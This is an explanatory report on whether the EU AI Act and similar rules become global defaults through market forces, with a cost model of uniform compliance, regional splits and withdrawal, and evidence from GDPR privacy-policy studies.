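# Do one jurisdiction's AI rules become global defaults? The evidence

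## What it means for a rule to become a global default

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through market forces or imitation, without a treaty. The California effect is the same process starting from a strict, large jurisdiction such as California. Scholars first described it for US environmental rules. Both terms reflect the claim that a company selling in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest law everywhere than to make a separate product for each market, so customers elsewhere buy products that meet a law their own legislators never passed.

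For AI, the practical question is whether the rest of the world gets the same product when one government binds developers. Suppose the EU requires a developer to reduce the chance that its model helps someone build a chemical weapon. The developer can sell one safer model worldwide (uniform compliance), sell the safer model in Europe and another version in Chicago and Nairobi (a regional split), or keep the model out of Europe or release it there late (withdrawal). Only uniform compliance extends the European rule's effect to Nairobi, although a customer there might also get the safer model because Kenya had passed a similar law.

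### Where the idea came from

*Trading up* (Vogel, 1995) describes a "California effect", in which car emission standards became stricter. Critics of free trade had feared the opposite, a "race to the bottom" in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. According to *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), the effect occurs because California has a large market and prefers strict rules. A business that wants to sell there must meet those rules, and economies of scale give it a reason to build its entire output to the same standard.

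When Congress held hearings on car standards in 1967, witnesses presented evidence that several states were preparing to follow California's example and adopt their own standards, according to a history by the US National Academies. The manufacturers argued that the nature of their production required a single national standard. The cost of making several versions was real, but the companies used it to argue for a federal law, while other states were copying California through legislation.

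The pattern may not extend far beyond cars. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) used the cost of complying with pollution rules in each US state from 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states followed California's changes. They found that California played at best a minor role, and its immediate neighbours did not appear to use it as a guideline. Because their measure covers pollution control spending as a whole, the result does not refute Vogel's account of cars, but it is evidence against extending that account to environmental policy in general.

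Bradford applied the argument globally in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article she expanded into a book in 2020. She argues that the EU can turn its standards into world standards through its market alone, but only under certain conditions concerning the market, the regulator and the product. Her examples include cosmetics, breakfast cereal, air conditioners and Facebook's privacy settings. Foreign companies seldom welcome the European rule, but they adjust because losing the European market would cost them more. Bradford therefore places the process between cooperation, where governments negotiate a common standard, and coercion, where one government threatens another.

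Bradford's account also conflicts with an earlier one by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who argued that rival standards emerge when great powers disagree. Bradford replies that where her conditions hold, companies converge on the stricter standard whether or not governments agree. AI is a fair test of the two views because the US government has openly resisted the EU's digital rules.

### Four ways a rule can travel

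Almada (2025) observes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that "Brussels effect" has become shorthand for almost any influence of EU law abroad. In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf distinguishes four processes called by that name. Each requires a different kind of evidence.

Most of the usual examples come from one law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to collect or use this data. It must tell people what it does with their data, let them see it and, in many cases, delete it if they ask. Companies may send personal data out of the EU only if it stays protected abroad. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

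A law has extraterritorial scope when its terms cover firms or conduct outside the jurisdiction that passed it. The GDPR binds a company in São Paulo that offers services to people in France, whatever Brazilian law requires. Showing this kind of reach requires both the article that defines the law's scope and a case in which a regulator questioned, ordered or fined someone abroad. When the Brazilian company protects its French customers' data, it is obeying a law that applies to it, so its conduct is not evidence that the rule has spread voluntarily.

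A rule has a de facto effect when it spreads through the market to places where no law requires companies to follow it, for example when a company gives its customers in Brazil the same protections it must give Europeans. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, cites Apple and Google as companies that adopted GDPR standards for their global market. A company's announcement is weak evidence of such an effect. Much better evidence would be a measured change in how a firm treats customers outside the rule's reach, at about the time the rule takes effect, with no such change at similar firms that have no European business. Without that comparison, a change that the whole industry was making anyway would look like European influence.

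Other governments may also write similar rules into their own law, which is the de jure effect. The GDPR inspired California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020, in Crum's account. Here the evidence is textual and historical: definitions or structures that match the earlier law, and a drafting record which shows that legislators worked from it. Similar aims are not enough, since two parliaments can react to the same problem independently. (Greenleaf counts extraterritorial scope as "de jure" as well; Bradford keeps the term for adoption by other legislatures, which is the clearer usage.)

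Scholars disagree about why legislators copy EU rules. In Bradford's account, exporters that already meet the EU standard lobby their governments to impose it on domestic competitors, which have not yet had to pay for compliance. Greenleaf replies that the de facto effect does not explain the adoption of GDPR provisions abroad, one of the most significant forms of EU influence. Crum points to countries' desire to keep data flowing to and from the EU, a motive specific to data protection. The AI Act contains no comparable condition on exports, so the spread of GDPR-style laws is poor evidence that countries will copy the EU on AI. Crum expects regulators, including the EU's, to watch one another and borrow selectively, which he calls experimentalist governance. If the EU and other jurisdictions borrow from each other, that would favour his view over Bradford's.

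The remaining channel is treaties and standards bodies. According to Almada, the EU arguably tried to shape the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI while it was being negotiated, and countries that join such a convention may write its terms into national law. To show European influence, a researcher would have to trace a provision from an EU text or negotiating position into the agreement, and from there into domestic statutes. The researcher would also have to check the direction of influence each time, because the EU can adopt provisions from elsewhere. Almada notes that the EU's AI Act incorporated a definition of an AI system drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

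Bradford excludes negotiated agreements from the Brussels effect but acknowledges that the EU pursues them alongside it. European officials evidently do not rely on the market alone to spread their AI rules. In November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

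### What the EU AI Act requires of model developers

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, said the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation". Most of the Act classifies AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build products on.

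Every provider of such a model must document it and pass the information to authorities and to the companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists these duties from a Commission statement, along with the heavier ones for the most advanced models. Providers of those must address risks of large-scale harm, including:

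- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

The Act presumes that a model is in this advanced class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A laboratory in California can therefore have to notify the Commission months before anyone in Europe uses its model. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice to meet the risk duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

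Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In practice, the strictest duties fall mainly on foreign developers. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the computing threshold for these duties, seven are American and one is European, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a critical analysis for a Washington think tank. But the duties cover only models on the European market, so a developer may lawfully sell a different model elsewhere or stay out of Europe.

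In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

| Date | What begins to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on the first group of practices, such as social scoring | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties | None |
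| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Added |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

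The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, attribute the postponement to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. There was also political pressure. A year earlier, Crum described how pushback from the US government and similar signals from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause. Bradford had predicted in 2014 that the strongest check on the EU's regulatory power would come from inside the EU. The postponement partly fits that prediction, but the American pressure does not.

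A provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR. Nagrath cites a ceiling of 7 percent, which is the Act's highest and applies to the banned practices. She objects that the Act counts revenue unrelated to AI. By her figures, Microsoft's turnover was $281.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, when its AI business was bringing in $13 billion a year. A 3 percent fine could therefore reach about $8.5 billion, close to two thirds of that AI revenue. A penalty that large is a strong reason to comply in Europe and also a reason to stay out of that market, but it gives no direct reason to change what customers elsewhere receive.

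The Commission began to use its powers within a month. On 29 August 2026 its AI Office sent binding requests for information to model providers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security practices in response, according to a report that Uuk summarises. That American companies are answering a European regulator is solid evidence of extraterritorial scope. It would be evidence of a de facto effect only if the companies changed something for users outside the EU as a result.

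The US states of California, New York and Illinois have their own laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### Why a halt raises the same question

A halt is a binding government order to stop training, releasing or serving some class of AI models. It goes further than the duties above, which let a developer keep selling once it has done its tests and paperwork. The Commission can already, however, restrict a single model's access to the European market. Whether a halt in one country would slow AI development worldwide depends on how rules spread to other countries, and an order to stop may spread less easily than a duty to test.

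The government ordering the halt could enforce it against companies within its legal reach. Beyond that reach, the halt would have to spread through one of the other channels, and the market channel looks weak. A developer that has made its model safer to satisfy the EU can sell that version in every country, and it saves money by selling only that one. But a developer ordered to stop serving a model has no compliant version to sell and still has paying customers abroad, so its commercial interest is to obey at home and keep serving the model elsewhere, if the order allows it.

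If the country where the leading developers work ordered them to stop training models, the order would affect customers everywhere at once, without any company choosing to extend it, because nobody can use a model that was never trained. The effect would last until a developer under another government trained an equivalent model. That developer would have to stop too only if its own government copied the halt or joined a treaty requiring one.

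## When one version for the whole world pays

A company will follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide, rather than offer regional versions or withdraw from that jurisdiction, if it earns more that way. Bradford's theory lists the conditions under which EU rules produce that result. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapts her conditions to AI and expresses the company's choice as an inequality. With one more step, the inequality also covers withdrawal, and it helps to explain why market forces spread some rules abroad but not others.

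### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford starts from market size. The strict market must be large enough that companies would rather obey its rules than lose it. If it is too small, they withdraw and the rule affects nobody abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung add that relative size matters too, because the larger the EU's share of a company's sales, the less the company gains by making a separate product for everyone else. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more, based on its share of world economic output. Estimates from AI spending and software sales were 20 and 22 percent, respectively. These figures cover all AI, so the EU's share of a frontier developer's sales could be quite different.

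The regulator must also be able to write workable rules and enforce them. If it cannot enforce them, companies can ignore them even in Europe, and those that do have no compliant product to sell elsewhere. Poor drafting raises the cost of compliance without achieving more, so more companies leave Europe or sell the compliant version only there. For instance, the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Siegmann and Anderljung judged that this requirement, taken literally, was close to impossible to meet.

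The next condition is stringency. A company can sell one version everywhere only if the version that satisfies the EU is also legal in other countries, which usually means the EU's rule is the strictest. If another government is stricter, its rule shapes the global version instead. If two governments make incompatible demands, the company has to make two versions. Almada doubts that the AI Act meets the stringency condition. He and Anca Radu have argued that the EU has only limited powers over fundamental rights, so other governments may protect those rights more strongly than the Act does.

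Bradford also requires an "inelastic" target, meaning that the regulated people or things don't move away in response to the rules. Consumers rarely move abroad to get a better product, but capital moves easily. A hedge fund that finds a financial product too expensive in the EU can buy it elsewhere. When the target can leave, the strict market shrinks and companies have less reason to serve it. Siegmann and Anderljung extend this condition to buyers outside the EU. A European buyer who dislikes the compliant AI product can only switch to human labour or older software. A buyer in Chicago can also choose a rival's AI product that is not restricted by EU rules, so offering the European version there is riskier for the company.

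Her last condition is non-divisibility, which means that making separate versions must be impractical or expensive. If separate versions are cheap, the company complies in Europe and sells a different version in other countries, even if the other four conditions hold. Software is often easy to vary by region, so this is the condition most in doubt for AI.

Siegmann and Anderljung add that a rule can spread abroad this way only through companies that sell in several regions. The EU's chemicals law had a strong effect abroad because the chemical industry is global, while its rules for metals had none because most metal producers sell regionally. A rule is also more likely to spread if a few large companies dominate the industry, as they do in AI, because they can all adopt the same version so that none loses customers to a less restricted rival. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that Google,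 Facebook and other large technology companies may have coordinated in this way when they applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

### From conditions to a calculation

Siegmann and Anderljung divide the company's choice into two decisions. It first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving under the new rule. If it stays, it builds a compliant version and then decides what to sell elsewhere. By then it has already paid the fixed costs of compliance, such as redesigning the product, so it needs to ask only whether the compliant version earns more abroad than a separate one would. It does if

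R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F₂ − D

where, counting only business outside the EU:

- R₁ is revenue from the compliant version, and V₁ is the part of its compliance cost that grows with sales, such as the wages of staff who oversee the system's decisions
- R₂ and V₂ are the same amounts for a separate version that does not meet the EU rule
- F₂ is the fixed cost of making that separate version meet other countries' rules
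- D is the cost of maintaining two versions, including duplicate development, testing and paperwork

The inequality makes the simplifying assumption that a product that meets the EU rule also meets every other country's rules. Siegmann and Anderljung also acknowledge that companies really make both decisions at once. A company might find two versions unprofitable and still stay in Europe with one, so the same comparison has to include withdrawal.

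Let P = R₂ − V₂ − F₂ be the company's profit elsewhere from the unrestricted version. Let S be its profit in the strict market before it pays for compliance, and C the cost of complying there. Let L be the profit it would lose elsewhere by selling the compliant version instead, so that R₁ − V₁ = P − L. The inequality then reduces to D > L, which means the company prefers one version to two if a second version would cost more than the profit it would lose elsewhere by selling only the compliant one.

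A company that withdraws keeps P. If it splits its product by region, it keeps P and earns S, but pays C and D. If it complies uniformly, it keeps P and earns S, but pays C and gives up L. Uniform compliance therefore beats withdrawal only if S − C > L, and a regional split beats withdrawal only if S − C > D.

The table shows three example rules with invented numbers. In each case P = 80, S = 20 and C = 5, so a fifth of the company's profit before compliance costs comes from the strict market.

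| Choice | Profit | Documentation duty (L = 1, D = 6) | Restriction on a user-facing feature (L = 10, D = 2) | Rule that weakens the model (L = 20, D = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | P | 80 | 80 | **80** |
| Regional split | P + S − C − D | 89 | **93** | 65 |
| Uniform compliance | P − L + S − C | **94** | 85 | 75 |

The documentation duty costs the company almost nothing abroad, because few customers reject a product for having better records. Running two sets of procedures would cost it 6, so it applies the duty everywhere. Customers notice when a feature disappears, and removing one for everyone would cost the company 10. If it can switch the feature off for European accounts at a cost of 2, it has no reason to remove it elsewhere.

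Under the rule that weakens the model, the company leaves Europe. Europe brings in only 15 after compliance costs, while training a second model would cost 30 and selling the weaker model everywhere would lose the company 20 abroad. Bradford's theory would predict uniform compliance, because the product is so hard to divide. But an expensive second version favours uniform compliance only if the compliant version sells nearly as well as the unrestricted one.

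The larger the strict market, the more profit the company will give up elsewhere to stay in it. With these numbers, it will accept a loss of up to 15 on a foreign profit of 80, or about 19 percent, before it does better to leave the strict market. If the strict market supplied 40 of the 100 instead, the limit would rise to 35 out of 60, or 58 percent.

A company pays C whether it splits its product by region or complies everywhere, so C doesn't affect the choice between them. A high compliance bill in Europe can drive a company out, but it doesn't make a company that stays more likely to extend the rule to other customers. Fines have a similar effect, with one exception. A company that sells two versions must work out which customers are European, and if the fine for a mistake is large, it will spend more on checking, which raises D. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this cost to stay low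 because they assumed regulators would accept a good-faith check, such as looking up the location of a user's IP address.

### Early forking in a language model

The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development the two versions must separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early separation "early forking". A company that builds a language model first collects a very large body of text and trains the model on it. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to shape its behaviour. After testing, it puts the model behind an interface, adds filters that block some requests or answers, and sets what each type of account may do.

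Rules about training data apply at the first of these stages. If a regulator forbids a company to train on certain material, adding a filter later doesn't undo the violation, because the company has already used the material. The company has to train a separate model for that market or train one model for all markets on data the regulator allows. A rule that a model must withstand attacks or unfamiliar situations can also require new data or a new training run. A company with two models has to test and maintain both, and it loses economies of scale in data, computing power and skilled staff. When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, an outside estimate put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, at $4.6 million, and the computing power used to train leading models was doubling about every six months.

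Other rules affect only the finished product. A company can add a line to the interface telling European users that they are talking to a machine, or turn off a feature for accounts in particular countries. Tesla did something similar with cars, which are harder to alter than chatbots. It used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe, to comply with a 2018 revision of the rules there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

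For many safety rules, a company can choose whether to comply during training or after it. A developer required to reduce the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical weapon, for example, could leave the relevant chemistry out of the training data, fine-tune the model to refuse such requests, or block dangerous answers with a filter. If the regulator accepts a filter, the developer could in principle run it only in Europe. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung left open the empirical question of how far fine-tuning and filters can replace changes to training.

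A company may keep one version worldwide even when splitting is cheap. Hardly any paying customer in Nairobi or Chicago wants instructions for a nerve agent, so refusing such requests everywhere loses almost no revenue, and L can be smaller than even a small D. A crude filter that also refuses legitimate questions from chemists loses more sales, which gives the developer a commercial reason to limit the filter to Europe.

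Some duties apply to a company's own procedures, and running a second set of procedures for other countries may make little sense. Anyone in the world can read a published summary of training data. A developer that secures a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run) secures them for users in every country. A risk assessment before release covers the model wherever the company sells it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to run a single risk-management system worldwide, since setting one up is mainly a fixed cost. Many of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are of this kind. Such a duty alone does little for customers abroad, because the product they use may not change, but they gain more if a risk assessment uncovers a fault and the company fixes it for everyone.

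A government can also undermine its own influence. If the EU required companies to train on European data, they would have to build separate models for Europe, and could then cheaply apply later EU rules to those models alone. A strict regulator might have read language in the 2021 draft as requiring European training data. Laws that require companies to keep personal data inside a country, such as those of China, India and Indonesia, also encourage companies to build separate models.

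### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung applied their model to the Commission's draft of April 2021 and gave a separate forecast for each type of rule.

| Type of rule in the draft | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | Many companies build one product for the world |
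| Duties for general-purpose models that others use in high-risk tasks | Likely for some | Depends on whether compliance requires changes to training |
| Duties for hiring and worker-management systems | Plausible | Depends on how regional the systems are and whether buyers value compliance |
| Duties for biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Buyers may treat EU compliance as a mark of trust |
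| Duties for government services, utilities and credit scoring | Unlikely | Suppliers and national rules are already regional |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but weak | Cheap to do everywhere and cheap to confine to Europe |
| Prohibitions | Unlikely | Companies keep the product out of the EU and sell it elsewhere |

Medical devices are their strongest example. Much of the cost of developing a device goes into studies that prove it safe and effective, so a company that changed the device for one region might have to run those studies again. Manufacturers usually design one product to satisfy both European and American regulators, and approval from those two gives access to many other markets.

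Within the high-risk category, Siegmann and Anderljung expected duties on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be the most likely to spread abroad. Once a company has made a model more robust, it spends little more to give the improvement to everyone. They were less sure about human oversight, because a company that extends it abroad must hire more people as its customers increase. That cost can become large. In content moderation, for example, one 2021 report put the number of Facebook's moderators at between 15,000 and 35,000.

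Prohibitions rarely spread, because they leave the company nothing to sell in the strict market. S falls to zero, and a company that extended the ban to other countries would lose P and gain nothing. The same arithmetic would apply to an order to stop serving a model. Siegmann and Anderljung allow two exceptions. A company might be able to redesign a banned product to make it lawful, and then use the new design everywhere. Their example was the draft's ban on subliminal manipulation, which a regulator might have applied to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. A ban might also change public opinion abroad and make the banned product embarrassing to sell. As a sign that companies respond to such pressure, they mention that Microsoft, Amazon and IBM said in 2020 that they would not supply facial recognition to US police. But those announcements came before the Commission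 proposed its ban, so they are evidence of pressure from American opinion, not of European influence.

When Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast for general-purpose models, the Commission's draft of the AI Act had no rules for such models, and EU governments were still debating whether to add some. The forecast was that a Brussels effect was plausible for large companies if the EU adopted something like a French proposal of May 2022, which tied the duties to high-risk uses. The final Act instead regulates these models through separate duties on documentation, copyright and severe risk. The forecast therefore supports a general expectation about large developers more than a prediction about any one of those duties.

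They also foresaw that a developer could avoid the rules by keeping a single model worldwide and forbidding customers to use it for regulated tasks. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 already ruled out applications that decided who was eligible for credit, jobs or housing. If many developers did this, the duties would change the models themselves very little, in Europe or elsewhere.

### Engler's case for a limited effect

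Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Washington think tank Brookings, analyzed the same draft and expected a smaller global effect. His full analysis, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, separates AI in physical products, AI in human services such as hiring, and transparency requirements. In a shorter version, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, he concludes that the Act would add to the EU's influence over some online platforms but might "otherwise only moderately shape international regulation". He and Anderljung debated the question in November 2022, and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published the exchange as *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*.

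Hiring software was Engler's main example. Vendors often build a separate model for each job at each client, using that client's data and accounting for the local language and employment law. They already produce many versions, so adding another set for Europe costs little. He thought such a vendor might well adopt European record-keeping everywhere, because a single system is simpler, but would not pay for risk management and human oversight where no authority required them. In the terms used above, D is low for the whole product, and L varies by duty.

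Engler accepted that separate versions of medical devices are expensive, but questioned whether the result would be a Brussels effect at all. The United States makes more medical technology than any other country and exports more of it to the EU than anywhere else. American companies and officials therefore help shape European standards, and he expected them to soften any large change. The industry had also just been through a bigger reform, the first revision of the EU's medical device rules in 20 years.

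Engler was sceptical about the overall effect but made an exception for platforms. LinkedIn runs a global website and would find it hard to maintain separate recommendation algorithms for European and other job seekers. Siegmann and Anderljung had already answered a version of this argument in their report. They agreed only for rules that require deep changes to the algorithm, since even LinkedIn could meet some duties with shallow changes made only in Europe. They were also less confident than Engler that companies would disclose chatbots worldwide.

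In the debate, Anderljung wondered whether he and Engler disagreed only about how to summarise their views. Both said the effect on Uber's system for assigning rides depended on whether the company used one algorithm or many, which neither knew. Their definitions explain part of the remaining disagreement. Siegmann and Anderljung count the spread of EU rules abroad as a Brussels effect whatever its cause, while Engler reserves the term for standards that the EU sets unilaterally. Unlike Engler, Anderljung drew the broader conclusion that uniform compliance works against the race to the bottom between governments, so AI companies worldwide should expect heavier regulation than that race alone would suggest.

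They disagreed more sharply about whether the EU should regulate general-purpose models at all. Engler objected that customers use these models for such different purposes that standards for the models themselves would do little to make any one use safer. Anderljung compared the models to utilities because so many products depend on them that a security weakness in one model would harm the whole market.

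Neither man had data on how companies behaved under the Act, which was still a draft. They were reasoning from the structure of each industry, and the frontier model industry is structured differently from hiring. A hiring vendor trains many small models for local clients, whereas a frontier developer trains a few very expensive ones and serves them to the world. Engler's argument about local versions is therefore weak for rules that affect how a model is trained. It is much stronger for rules that a developer can meet with filters and account settings, because the developer can then produce another version cheaply, as a hiring vendor can.

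### Where the calculation can fail

The model requires a company to price each option, but reputation is hard to price. Reputation can make the compliant version more valuable abroad, and if L is then negative, the company gains by selling that version everywhere. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand, for example, take the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. Reputation can also make a regional split more expensive. Critics have attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries than in Europe, and an AI company's own employees might protest against a similar double standard. In the restricted-feature example, a split earns 8 more than uniform compliance, so the company would change its decision only if bad publicity cost it more than 8.

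Publicity can discourage a company from offering different versions only if outsiders can see the difference. Siegmann and Anderljung describe some AI systems as credence goods, an economist's term for products whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them. Customers can easily notice a missing feature, but few could tell whether the model they use in Nairobi went through weaker safety tests than the one in Paris. A company therefore risks less criticism when it varies the protections that matter most from one market to another. Customers abroad may also assume that a European version is a reduced one, which would raise L even if the two versions performed equally well.

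Until regulators and courts have interpreted a new law, a company does not know what compliance will cost or whether the version it built to comply actually does. It may therefore prefer to wait, an option that a comparison of three fixed choices leaves out. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to launch in other markets first and take on the European costs later. Such a company gives up some European profit while it waits but can still enter once the rules are clearer.

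Courts in other countries can also affect whether a company sells one version worldwide. If a company's European risk assessment reveals a fault, an American court may conclude that the company had good reason to suspect the same fault in its American product. Fear of a lawsuit could lead the company to repair both. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively suggest that it might instead lead the company to separate its products and risk teams so that what it learns in Europe does not apply elsewhere.

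Finally, the inequality leaves out governments outside the EU, and the US government openly resists the EU's digital rules. If a government punished its own companies for applying EU rules at home, L would rise and they would have more reason to split their products. If it threatened the EU and the Commission enforced its rules less firmly as a result, companies would have less reason to comply even in Europe. Companies can also add to this pressure. According to Bradford, exporters that comply with EU rules have a motive to lobby for similar laws at home. A company that has split its product lacks that motive, and Almada expects that some businesses may use their influence against the EU's rules instead.

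## What studies of privacy rules measured

In the spring of 2018, companies running websites outside the EU had to decide what to do about the GDPR, and researchers have since measured some of their choices. Privacy law should be a favourable test for the Brussels effect. Bradford considers the de facto effect particularly strong there because she thinks digital companies find it difficult and expensive to vary their data practices by market. The legal scholar Gregory Shaffer predicted much the same in 2000. If companies can easily give Americans less privacy than Europeans, the cost argument fails in a field where its supporters were especially confident.

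A fair test has to leave out people the GDPR already protects. The law covers people in the EU and anyone elsewhere whose data a business unit in the EU handles. It does not usually cover an American company's dealings with an American customer, so any GDPR right the company gives that customer is voluntary.

Researchers have looked for such voluntary changes in the wording of privacy policies, the rights those policies grant, and the technical behaviour of websites. Their findings depend heavily on which of these they measured.

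### Frankenreiter's privacy policies

Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites week by week from November 2017 to October 2019. A privacy policy states what personal data a company collects and what it does with them. Companies outside the EU ran 357 of the sites, which were among the most visited in the United States. For these sites, he collected the version of the policy that American visitors saw. The other 336 sites served Germany and the United Kingdom, then still an EU member, and were mainly a comparison group.

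He studied privacy policies because outsiders cannot see most of what a company does with data. Policies are imperfect evidence of practice, but companies have reason to follow them because the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against those that don't. Privacy professionals he interviewed dismissed the idea that companies whose policies give Europeans special rights would quietly extend them to everyone.

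American privacy policies changed abruptly when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. In the two weeks around that date, the American sites added almost 20 percent new text on average, far more than at any other time in the study. Between April and July, 178 of the 357 sites added at least 10 percent, compared with only 20 between the previous November and February. The timing leaves little doubt that the GDPR affected policies that companies wrote for Americans.

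But most of the changes were modest. From April to July 2018, 133 American sites added no new text. Only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook, the companies that supporters of the Brussels effect usually cite. The average American policy grew about 17 percent longer, compared with about 60 percent for the European ones.

A company can add text to its privacy policy without giving American users new rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but offered access, correction and deletion only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A program that counts new words would still record a large change in the policy Americans saw.

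To deal with this problem, Frankenreiter used a smaller sample of 150 American and 96 European sites. Human coders compared each site's privacy policy from April 2018 with its policy from October 2018, checking nine GDPR requirements. Seven were user rights, such as the right to have data deleted, and two concerned the company's legal grounds for collecting data. The coders recorded whether the company met each requirement for everyone, only for people in the EU, or for nobody.

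| Policies in October 2018 | Average number of requirements met (of nine) | Sites that met more than half |
|---|---|---|
| European sites | 6.13 | 73 of 96 (76%) |
| American sites, for EU users | 2.98 | 52 of 150 (35%) |
| American sites, for US users | 1.23 | 10 of 150 (7%) |

The European average had been only 1.57 in April, so the coding clearly captured responses to the law. Americans also gained a little. Of the 150 American sites, 44 raised the protection they offered US users and 10 lowered it. But 58 of the 150 promised EU users more protection than US users.

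Frankenreiter concludes in his abstract that most American online services treat Europeans and Americans differently, but only 58 of the 150 sites in his hand-coded sample (39 percent) did so. His figures show a majority only among sites that strengthened their protections between April and October, most of which withheld at least some of the improvement from Americans. The other 92 sites treated both groups alike, but at least 82 of them met four or fewer of the nine requirements for either group, so in most cases equal treatment meant that Europeans had few written rights too.

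He also compared the policies of 67 companies that ran separate American and European versions of their sites. Of these, 33 added considerably more new text to the European policy than to the American one. Differences between American and European firms cannot explain this result, because the same company wrote both policies. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites on 22 May 2018 but left the American policy unchanged. The new European text suggested that Amazon had stopped tracking emails in the EU and no longer used the location of mobile visitors there. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, published a policy on its German site that explained GDPR rights at length, and did not change its American policy until January 2020.

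These companies produced two versions without apparent difficulty, so D, the cost of a second version in the cost model, seems to have been low. This is evidence against the theory that technical difficulty forces companies to apply European privacy rights everywhere.

### How three quarters of firms can use one policy

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis reached what looks like the opposite result in *Filling the Void* (*Journal of Law and Empirical Analysis*, 2024). They hand-coded the policies on firms' US-facing and EU-facing websites and found that 75 percent of the firms used the same policy for both. The sample contained 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two authors.

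The two had noticed the pattern during research for an earlier article, *Contracting for Personal Data* (2019). Many firms had revised their American privacy policies in ways that seemed to follow the GDPR, such as promising to tell users about security breaches and to give them copies of their data on request. According to Frankenreiter's summary of that article, policies became more protective between 2014 and 2018 on matters the GDPR covers, but compliance remained fairly low and varied by industry.

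The 75 percent figure and his results are compatible, because a company can use one document and still grant different rights. Pinterest, for example, had a single policy with a clause for Europeans, so it would count as treating everyone alike in a tally of shared policies but not in his coding. A single policy can also be weak for everyone. Davis told NYU Law that compliance was imperfect even in the EU, and that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR.

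The samples differ too. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with websites for both markets, which had an EU policy they could reuse at home. Frankenreiter's hand-coded sample came from the most visited websites in the United States, whether or not they did much business in Europe, so some had no obvious reason to think about the GDPR.

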